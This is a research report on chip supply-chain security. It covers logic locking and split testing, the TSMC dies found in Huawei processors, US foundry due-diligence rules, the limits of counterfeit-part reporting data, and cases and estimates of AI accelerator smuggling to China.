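Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, proposed that the designer, not the factory, should decide which dies have passed. In their version, the factory had to send the designer a number from each die and wait for a test key before it could continue. For 10,000 wafers of 63 dies, this would mean 630,000 separate exchanges before packaging and hundreds of thousands more afterward. Rahman and colleagues' revised version lets the factory send its results in batches:

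1. Each die generates a random number and stores it permanently. It uses the number to lock its circuits and scramble its test results, then encrypts the number with the designer's public key.
2. The foundry tests the locked dies. It sends the designer their identities, encrypted numbers and scrambled results.
3. The designer decrypts each number and calculates what a working die with that number should have returned. If the results match, the die passes.
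4. The foundry marks the passing dies and sends the wafers for cutting and packaging.
5. The designer sends the packaging company a new random number, which changes the scrambling. The company therefore can't skip the second test and send back the foundry's results.
6. The packaging company tests the finished chips and returns the new results.
7. The designer sends an unlocking key for each chip that passes. The packaging company stores it permanently in the chip, and the other chips stay locked.

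The lock relies on a convenient property of XOR. Let s be the signal on one wire, t₁ and t₂ two bits of the die's random number, and k one bit of the unlocking key. The gate's output is

s ⊕ t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ k

where ⊕ means XOR. If k equals t₁ ⊕ t₂, the other terms cancel and the output is s, the correct signal. The foundry can't calculate k because the die reveals its random number only in encrypted form.

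Under this scheme, the factory gains nothing by reporting a false yield. It could falsify the results for 31,500 good dies, but the designer would then send no keys for them, leaving the factory with 31,500 locked dies. If the factory made 667 extra wafers and submitted honest results, the designer would see more passing dies than it had ordered and could withhold the extra keys.

Other researchers have proposed variations. Plaza and Markov (2014) designed a lock that leaves test results intact, so a factory can test a die before anyone unlocks it. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combines a split test with a circuit meant to protect both the chip's designer and the owners of circuit blocks that the designer licenses.

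All these schemes treat the designer as the victim. But the designer of a governed accelerator might also profit from selling unregistered chips, and could issue extra keys. The regulator would therefore need some control over the keys. For example, the designer could judge the test results while the regulator released one key for each registered chip. The designer's private key would also need strong protection, because a factory that stole it could work out every die's unlocking key.

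### Broken locks

According to *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), logic locking can in principle prevent piracy by foundries, test facilities, users and the companies that assemble chip designs, whereas passive metering can stop only piracy by test facilities and users. Locking has this advantage only if the locks withstand attack, and researchers have broken several kinds. The paper describes a decade in which new locking schemes repeatedly led to new attacks.

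*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) tested several current locks on a 32-processor server, allowing each attack up to three days. Existing attacks broke the locks with little computation. The paper concludes that attackers have broken, or will break, locks that do not use proven cryptography. It proposes combining a lock with a lightweight cipher, and the standard attacks failed to find the key to this design within three days.

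However, three days on one server is a modest test. If the accelerators sold for $20,000 each, 31,500 of them would be worth $630 million, so a thief could afford far more computing than that. A thief might also get the key another way. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking* warns that with a traditional lock, a leaked key can expose the complete design.

Work on cipher-based locks continues, including *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (October 2026). No maker of AI accelerators appears to have publicly adopted the secure split test. For now, a regulator should use locks to supplement physical counts, not replace them, because breaking a lock does not change the number of wafers or memory stacks.

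### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The closest real case involves about 90 times as many dies as the yield example, and apparently no false count. In October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. US export rules, which apply to TSMC because its factories use American technology, barred it from supplying Huawei without a license.

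The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Unlike Huawei, Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this (TrendForce, 2024). Reuters reported that it was unclear how the die had reached Huawei's product.

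Estimates of the number of dies range from 2 million to almost 3 million:

- Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's order and that they had probably gone to Huawei, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.
- Government officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the CSIS report.
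- Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis put the figure at 2.9 million dies from about $500 million worth of wafers, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. This works out to about $172 per die.

The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay at least $1 billion to settle the case. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion would be the maximum if Patel's estimate of the wafers' value is right. No settlement appears to be public.

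The dies remained useful after TSMC stopped shipping them. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix, which made the memory, have said they stopped dealing with Huawei after the export restrictions. If so, the memory probably came from old stock or intermediaries. A regulator who starts counting memory only after finding the dies may be too late.

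This was diversion, not overproduction. Somebody had misled TSMC about where the dies were going, but as far as the public record shows, TSMC made and delivered the dies its customer ordered. Its yield reports could have been accurate, and an audit of its wafers, scrap and shipments could have accounted for every die. A split test would not have helped either, because the customer would have received the keys.

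Someone could still have used TSMC's count to raise an alarm by asking what the customer was doing with so many dies. TechSpot argues that TSMC could not have known the dies were for Huawei but should have been suspicious. A small company known mainly for its links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, had ordered a complex, expensive AI die. An auditor could also have asked where 2 million dies had gone for packaging and who had supplied the memory.

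### Checking the customer

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, tightened the rules for foundries. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer may misstate a chip's performance and that the foundry often can't check. The contract may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and performance can be hard to judge even with it. A customer could also order a die just below the level that triggers extra scrutiny, then have another company package it into something more powerful.

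The rule therefore makes foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. They can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The chip comes from a designer that BIS has approved. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
- An approved packaging company attests to the approximate number of transistors in the finished product. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including TSMC itself.
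- The designer is "authorized", which means that it meets conditions on where it and its parent company have their headquarters, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS.

For authorized designers, the foundry must file a quarterly report that lists each product and the quantity sold. It must also answer questions on a form about the customer, such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has listed a shipping company as the final destination. In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave designers until December 31 to apply for approval, after which applicants can keep their authorized status for 180 days.

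These reports would not be enough to reconcile a factory's output. They cover quantities sold, but the rule does not require figures for wafers started, yield or scrap. The requirement also leaves out approved designers, so it does not cover Nvidia's accelerators. BIS wanted to learn about unfamiliar customers, but a registry would need production figures for familiar ones too.

On November 19, 2026, BIS published another rule, mainly about remote access to AI chips in data centers. It also narrows the ways to overcome the 2025 presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lee (2026), writing in South Korea's Electronic Times, says the rule sharply cuts back the route through approved packaging companies. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through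 shell companies in third countries.

According to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, foundries can no longer rely on the specifications customers give them, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, who have to prove that their chips comply with the rules. The controls reach back to 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old, so the delay could also affect chips for phones, televisions and cars.

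## Judging whether the measures work

Companies and agencies filed 261 reports of suspected counterfeit parts to the GIDEP database in fiscal 2011 and 43 in fiscal 2015. This fall is one sign that the defense measures against counterfeits work. Better purchasing probably explains some of it, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many counterfeits went unnoticed or unreported.

### Fewer reports to GIDEP

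GIDEP was missing most cases even before the decline. Livingston (2013), in *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends*, notes that companies and agencies submitted only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, years in which Senate staff found about 1,800 cases. GAO later counted 526 reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2015:

| Who reported | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent distributors | 152 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
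| Test laboratories | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment makers | 27 | 76 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| Government agencies | 2 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Others | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 261 | 126 | 52 | 44 | 43 |

Two unusual events inflated the early totals. In late 2010 GIDEP began an amnesty during which companies could report a part without naming its supplier. Most of the extra reports came from distributors, who filed few afterward. Then the Senate inquiry prompted contractors to search their stock, where they found counterfeits they had missed. Livingston, an engineer at the defense company BAE Systems, found that one contractor had filed nearly half of the reports published between the Senate hearing in November 2011 and July 2013.

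Without the distributors and test laboratories, the yearly totals are 37, 111, 36, 34 and 29. This looks like a one-year spike followed by a return to roughly the earlier level, which is much weaker evidence of a decline than a drop from 261 to 43. Five companies (three distributors and two equipment makers) filed 225 of the 526 reports, so a few companies also had a large effect on the figures.

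The number of reports stayed low even after reporting became mandatory for defense agencies in 2013 and larger contractors in 2014. Agencies and contractors told GAO that they were encountering fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. That is plausible, but the audit also found many suspect parts that were never reported to GIDEP.

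### What GAO's audit found

The Defense Department did not check whether its own agencies were reporting. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed no reports in five years and said they relied on their contractors to report. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, filed nine.

GAO compared GIDEP with a Navy-run system in which several defense agencies record defective parts. Between October 2010 and August 2015, agencies labeled 268 entries in that system as suspect counterfeits, but only 10 had clearly reached GIDEP. DLA was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of the 268, but GAO found only one related GIDEP report from DLA. Some of the missing entries were probably false alarms, since a first suspicion can quickly prove wrong, but defense officials said at least some should have been reported to GIDEP.

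Agencies also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. The Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, gives points for each test result, with more for reliable tests, and reports a part once the total passes a threshold. This usually takes a week to a month. DLA at first reported such parts only as "nonconforming", meaning they did not meet the specification, and restricted the report to government readers. It called a part counterfeit only after a criminal investigation confirmed it, which could take five to seven years.

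This choice of label affects later statistics as well as warnings. For example, the Department of Energy's (2025) review of its own suspect and counterfeit items from 2004 to July 2025 excluded items reported as merely defective. It would therefore have missed any counterfeit mislabeled as defective.

DLA's defenders argued that an early report could alert a suspect. Investigators from the department's criminal service told GAO that they sometimes needed a delay, but that this was uncommon. Contractors worried that a supplier might sue them if the part turned out to be genuine. The 2011 law protects companies that make a reasonable effort to check before reporting, but the contractors disagreed about whether this protection was enough. Almost half of the 526 reports did not name a supplier, so other buyers had trouble finding the same parts in their own stock.

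Finally, government agencies restricted 29 of their 43 reports to government readers, although industry accounted for 96 percent of downloads of suspect counterfeit reports. Comparing two counts suggests how much companies were missing. Livingston, who had a contractor's access, found three Defense Department reports for the two and a half years from January 2011, while GAO, which had the whole database, counted 26 from defense agencies in fiscal 2012 alone.

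### Six years to change the policy

The department agreed to fix these problems and planned to issue a new instruction in fiscal 2017, but did not issue it until August 2022. The instruction assigns responsibility for overseeing reports, points agencies to standards for deciding when a part is suspect, and explains when agencies may restrict a report. According to Defense News' *Fake parts* (2022), it also requires the heads of defense agencies to ensure that suspect parts are entered in GIDEP within 60 days.

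GAO closed its three recommendations on reporting after finding that they had been implemented. A fourth recommendation asked the department to tell contractors how it would judge their anti-counterfeiting systems, and GAO closed it because the department had published fuller guidance in December 2016. A separate rule extended GIDEP reporting to contractors of civilian agencies from December 2019, according to ERAI's *New FAR Requires Government Suppliers to Screen for and Report Counterfeits*.

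GAO's notes on closing the recommendations cite these documents but give no new count of reports. Yearly GIDEP totals after fiscal 2015 do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies now report a larger share of what they find.

### ERAI's longer record

ERAI, the private industry database, has published more recent figures and collects many more reports than GIDEP. From 2011 through 2015 it received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits, over seven times GIDEP's total. ERAI and agency officials told GAO that this was largely because companies can report to ERAI anonymously.

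The totals below include parts that failed to meet specifications without clear signs of counterfeiting. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published percentages.

| Year | Parts reported to ERAI |
|---|---|
| Peak in the early 2010s | about 1,120 |
| 2017 | 771 |
| 2018 | 797 |
| 2019 | about 940 |
| 2021 | about 570 |
| 2022 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055 |
| 2025 | 748 |

In *The Evolving Landscape of Counterfeit Part Mitigation*, Sink estimates the peak and puts the 2023 total 30 percent below it.

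Several of the later changes have little to do with defense measures. In 2018 a worldwide shortage of capacitors, small components that store electric charge, gave counterfeiters a new market. Capacitors rose from under 3 percent of reported parts in the previous decade to 14 percent, according to ERAI (2018). Their share grew again the next year, when total reports increased by 18 percent, according to Akhoundov's *2019 ERAI Reported Parts Statistics*.

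ERAI told SMT007 Magazine (2024) that reports fell in 2020 because the pandemic had closed factories and fewer people were at work to file them. Reports rose by 35 percent in 2022, partly because companies were returning to normal operations, according to Akhoundov's *2022 Annual Report*. The high total for 2024 includes a single batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported. Without it, the increase over ERAI's 2023 total is about 3 percent, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*.

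The total can also stay steady while the mix of reporting organizations changes. US organizations reported 65 percent of the parts in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025, according to Akhoundov. The total was nearly the same in both years, but the number reported by US organizations fell from about 500 to about 290. Equipment makers reported under 1 percent in 2025, or about seven parts, which are very unlikely to be all the suspect parts they found worldwide that year.

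Customs seizures and court cases are even harder to interpret. US Customs and Border Protection's *IPR Annual Report FY 2018* (2019) records 213 seizures of counterfeit computer networking equipment, 25 percent more than the year before. These seizures were of equipment, not loose chips, and their number depends on how many shipments officers inspect. A law professor told the symposium Sink attended that no owner of an electronic component trademark had filed a civil suit over counterfeits in 15 years.

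### Four ways to get a number of reports

A simple formula shows why a fall in reports is ambiguous:

reports = N × p × d × r

Here N is the number of lots that buyers purchase, p is the share that are counterfeit, d is the chance that a buyer detects a counterfeit lot, and r is the chance that the buyer reports it. Only the number of reports is public.

As an invented example, suppose that buyers purchase 10,000 lots in a year, of which 2 percent are counterfeit. They detect half of these and report 40 percent of those they detect, which makes 40 reports. The next year there are only 20. Any of three changes could be responsible:

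| | Counterfeit lots | Detected | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Second year, if buyers choose better suppliers | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Second year, if counterfeits are harder to detect | 200 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Second year, if buyers report less often | 200 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The military is much safer in the first case and in more danger than before in the second. Akhoundov's *2017 ERAI Reported Parts Analysis* gave all three explanations for that year's decline. It also cited more customs seizures and counterfeiters giving up. Progress can also leave the number of reports unchanged, for example if the share of counterfeits halves while inspectors become twice as good at finding them.

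People with access to the same database have drawn different conclusions. The contractors GAO interviewed in 2015 thought counterfeits were becoming rarer in defense supplies. In 2022 GIDEP's manager, Jim Stein, told Defense News that counterfeits had become more numerous and more sophisticated over two decades. Both could be right, if buyers became more careful while the counterfeit problem on the open market got worse.

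### The missing denominator

To find out how many counterfeits get through, someone would have to examine a random sample of the parts that buyers accepted. No public program does this regularly. GAO recommended that the Defense Department and NASA track how often bad parts, including counterfeits, enter their supplies, but neither had done so by 2016.

The available substitutes all measure something else. The Commerce Department's survey found that 39 percent of organizations had encountered counterfeits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Counterfeit Military Parts?*, but this is a share of organizations, not of parts. Commercial laboratories know what fraction of their samples fail, and Read reports that most of the components White Horse tested in May 2026 met their specifications. But customers choose which parts to send and are more likely to pay to test those they have reason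 to doubt.

DLA came closer to having the right data. Its test centers completed over 58,000 tests between fiscal 2011 and March 2015, including 8,925 on electronic parts. Some of these parts were picked at random from stock, while others were tested because the seller was new or had a poor record, or because users had complained. If DLA had kept the results of the random checks separate, it could have estimated the share of bad parts on its shelves. But its results did not distinguish suspected counterfeits from other parts that failed.

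Equipment failures are no substitute either. In June 2020 an Air Force pilot, David Schmitz, died after his ejection seat malfunctioned and his parachute did not open. The Air Force's research laboratory said the seat might have contained up to ten counterfeit or faulty chips and transistors, but that it needed more analysis to tell whether they were counterfeit. If the cause is uncertain even after a death, a technician who replaces a dead circuit board is unlikely to find out whether a counterfeit caused the failure. Failure records also omit counterfeits that still work.

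### A study that would supply it

A useful study would have three parts: planting known counterfeits, sampling stock at random, and buying the same parts from different kinds of seller.

In the first part, the government would plant counterfeits in real purchases without telling the buyer's inspectors. A cooperating distributor would deliver them with ordinary paperwork. Each chip would have a secret identifying mark, and a safety officer would remove any that passed inspection before anyone soldered them to a board. To estimate d and r separately, the study would record whether inspectors caught each lot and whether they then reported it within 60 days.

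Suppose the government plants 200 lots and inspectors miss 30, or 15 percent. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent. This is accurate enough to be useful, but the study would need more lots to compare types of counterfeit. If it included only ten lots of clones and inspectors caught all ten, the true miss rate for clones could still be as high as 26 percent.

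The choice of counterfeits matters more than the number. Seized chips are easy to obtain, but somebody has already caught them, so a study that used only these would overstate how well inspectors detect counterfeits. The government would also have to commission convincing clones. It could imitate overproduced parts by using genuine chips with invented records, which only a check with the manufacturer would expose. Some lots should mix genuine and counterfeit parts. Stein described reels of capacitors on which the first 100 were authentic and the counterfeits began farther back, so an inspector who tested only the start of the reel would miss them.

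The second part would estimate how many counterfeits are already in stock. Suppose examiners draw 3,000 lots at random and confirm 15 as counterfeit, or 0.5 percent. If they find only three-quarters of the counterfeits planted in the sample, the real number is probably closer to 20, or 0.67 percent. With counterfeits this rare, tests that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of genuine lots would produce about 30 false alarms, twice the number of counterfeits found. The original manufacturer would therefore need to confirm each finding. DLA took a step toward this in fiscal 2015 with a pilot program that shared inventory information with manufacturers to identify counterfeits.

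For the third part, buyers would order the same part numbers from authorized suppliers, approved distributors and other brokers, then send all the parts to a laboratory without saying where each came from. GAO's undercover purchases covered only sellers on internet platforms, so they can't be used to compare these groups. With 300 purchases from each group, the study would detect a difference between counterfeit rates of 5 percent and 1 percent about four times in five.

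A registry would make it easier for a regulator of AI accelerators to draw a random sample, but the sample would not include accelerators that had never been registered. The regulator would need another test for those, such as hiding a few unregistered accelerators in cooperating data centers to see whether inspectors found them.

### Comparing the evidence

None of the five measures has had a test like this in ordinary use. The best evidence for each is quite different:

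| Measure | Best available data | What is still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted sourcing | Most suppliers named in GIDEP reports were independent distributors | How much the purchasing rules reduced counterfeits |
| Inspection | Laboratories have caught many counterfeits, including those GAO bought | How many they miss |
| Marking | A laboratory could distinguish marked chips from unmarked ones in trials | That marks expose or deter counterfeits |
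| Embedded identity | A prototype dielet worked inside a chip's package | That it would work reliably in large numbers and resist attack |
| Certified factories | Assessors have checked sites, staff and procedures | That accredited sites suffer less tampering |

The case for restricted sourcing is the strongest. GAO found the names of 319 suppliers in GIDEP reports, and 88 percent of them were independent distributors. This figure, too, has to be compared with the distributors' share of all lots sold. If they sold 10 percent of all lots and 88 percent of the counterfeit ones, counterfeits would be 66 times as common in their lots as in everyone else's. Buyers also test distributors' parts more, which exaggerates the difference, but even if they tested them ten times as often, the ratio would still be almost 7. If distributors sold half of all lots, however, that difference in testing could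 account for the entire gap.

There is also good reason to expect the measure to work, because a chip that goes straight from the factory to the buyer has had no opportunity to become a recycled part. The data do not show how much the purchasing rules changed buyers' behavior. At least three of the seven contractors GAO interviewed had systems against counterfeits before the rules required them, and four had met resistance from subcontractors who thought the rules did not apply to them. Comparing large contractors with the small businesses exempt from the system clause might help measure the rules' effect, if both kept records of how many counterfeits they found.

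There is plenty of data on when inspection succeeds but very little on when it fails. The nearest thing to a blind test is a program started by a defense contractor, which sent samples of defective parts to its own and outside laboratories to see how accurately they identified counterfeits. The program later expanded to government and university laboratories. NASA's laboratories took part because the agency lacked confidence in outside ones. Each participant can compare its results with those of the others, whose names are confidential. Buyers choosing a laboratory would benefit from the same information. But laboratories that know they are taking part may be more careful than usual, so the results probably reflect their best work rather than their normal work.

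The evidence for marking and embedded identity mostly concerns whether the technology functions. DLA does not appear to have published a count of counterfeits that DNA marks exposed, and no results from SHIELD's planned trial with planted counterfeits seem to be public.

Factory accreditation has the least evidence of effectiveness, partly because deliberate tampering seems to be rare. If assessors find no tampering at a site, the controls may work, nobody may have tried, or the assessors may have missed it. The department could learn more by secretly giving an accredited company a slightly altered design file and seeing whether its checks catch the change. Until someone runs such a test, the case for accreditation depends on the reasonable belief that a company with cleared staff and careful custody records is harder to infiltrate.

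## When the holder does not want the chip identified

The defense record is a better guide to authenticating AI accelerators than to finding smuggled ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Defense rules rely on a cooperative buyer, a holder who wants to know whether a part is genuine and helps to find out. This buyer pays for tests, keeps purchase records, reports suspect parts and loses money if a counterfeit gets through.
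2. A diverted accelerator is a genuine chip. It passes laboratory tests, matches its maker's records and answers an electronic challenge with the right key.
3. Whoever has it is an adversarial holder, someone who gains if the chip's identity or location stays hidden. Reporting the chip could cost this person the hardware, any future supply and possibly their freedom.
4. The regulator therefore has to do the buyer's share of the work, at a site that somebody else controls.

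The first step gives defense buyers a little too much credit, since Boeing was slow to report the used chip in the P-8A and the Defense Logistics Agency reported few of the suspect parts it found. But neither gained from having counterfeits in military equipment. If reporting was this poor among buyers who shared the government's aim, a regulator should expect almost no reports from holders who oppose that aim.

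### The two cases side by side

| | Counterfeit part | Diverted accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the truth | The buyer, and usually the original manufacturer | The regulator |
| Who has physical control | The buyer, who can open or destroy samples | The holder, who decides what an inspector sees |
| For how long | From delivery onward; the seller has lost access | For the chip's whole working life |
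| Who pays | The buyer pays for tests and often for replacements | The regulator pays to search, and the holder pays to hide |

An adversarial holder has more opportunity to deceive inspectors than a counterfeiter does, because the holder keeps the chips. A counterfeiter has to prepare a chip for tests that the buyer will choose, and can't alter it after delivery. The holder can learn what inspectors ask for, move chips between visits and change labels the night before an inspection. One thorough inspection can also settle permanently whether a part is counterfeit, but the holder can move an accelerator the day after an inspector checks its location.

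The manufacturer's interests are different too. A counterfeit can take a sale from the company whose name it carries, so that company has a reason to help customs officers check the label. The manufacturer of a diverted accelerator has already been paid for it and loses no revenue when it is smuggled, though the company may still want to obey the law and protect its reputation.

Another problem is that BIS, the US export-control agency, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This shortage is part of the case for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

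### Serial numbers on dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without licenses. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their user. Prosecutors allege that a shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

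Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants worked to have the holds removed and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. One of them allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the group filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers.

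Some of the same replicas were in the warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Prosecutors say that before the inspection, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and a broker unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), also alleges that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China.

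The method had been public for a year. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other servers.

A sticker shows only the number somebody put on a box. If the inspectors had powered up a few servers of their own choosing and tested whether the accelerators could prove their identity with a stored key, the replicas would have failed. Authentication is therefore still useful against an adversarial holder because it exposes decoys, although the diverted chips themselves would pass. But it requires electricity, equipment and time, which an inspector in a warehouse full of sealed boxes may not have. The fact that the servers were still in boxes was also a warning sign, because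 a company that pays $2.5 billion for AI servers would normally use them.

The case also shows that people on the seller's side can be adversaries. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, and prosecutors say the aim was to increase sales. The company is not a defendant. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), so much of this account is still allegation. In a separate case a week earlier, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

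### Estimating how many chips get through

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a similar central estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Because many of these chips are newer and faster than Nvidia's H100, Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power equals that of about 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

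Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful channels. The other multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100s, and their ranges overlap heavily.

The known cases cover about 157,000 chips, including about 80,000 from the Super Micro case. Another 50,000 come from a gap in the inventory of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

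To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling anyone detects. In simplified form,

total = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true ÷ share detected

If 80 percent of the alleged 157,000 chips really reached China, the total depends on detection as follows:

| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 157,000 |
| 25% | 502,000 |
| 10% | 1.26 million |

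Epoch AI's middle guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the ten or more known schemes are only a minimum, and that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is still hidden.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate 378,000 through 2025, and Epoch AI modeled its gray-market calculation on CNAS's. Part of the underlying evidence is a set of 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS (2025) found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000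 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

Even so, these figures are better in one way than any for counterfeits. Accelerators come from a few companies that know how many they have sold, so investigators can look for a shortfall without finding any smuggled chips. The Megaspeed gap was discovered this way.

### Seizures at an airport

Customs officers don't need a holder's cooperation to inspect cargo. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, on their way from one Asian country to another. The shipment lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025, and the paperwork listed the servers as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate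 behind five smuggling attempts but would not name the destination.

In June, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the paperwork described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) puts the value of the seizures linked to the suspected syndicate at more than 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million.

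These seizures are small compared with the suspected trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports. The seizures come to less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion difference. They took place in a later year, and some of the difference may be innocent, for example if the two countries record goods in transit differently. But if Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly right, customs is missing most of the traffic.

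US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker is the closest a regulator can get to following a chip without the holder's help, but it works only until somebody finds it or throws away the packaging that holds it. Smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes have a good chance of doing one or the other.

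### Genuine chips in weapons

Markings on ordinary chips can show when a genuine part was made, even after it has been diverted. On August 12, 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, near Kyiv. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026), citing a Ukrainian intelligence document, reported that the drone carried parts only a few months old. Investigators read date codes on 12 parts, seven of them from 2026, according to *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, 2026). The latest code, from March 2026, was on a timing chip with the markings of CTS, an Illinois company. The United States had barred unlicensed exports to Russia's military four years earlier.

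Ukraine identified the parts by their labels, so some may have been re-marked with false dates. But the drone contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from US companies, and two of the manufacturers, in replies relayed by YAC News, did not dispute that the parts were theirs.

The timing chip went from factory to wreckage in about five months, including the time it took to sell it, move it to Russia, build it into a drone and launch the drone. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* describes similar speed earlier in the year, when drones used in late March contained US parts made in late 2025. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in other countries.

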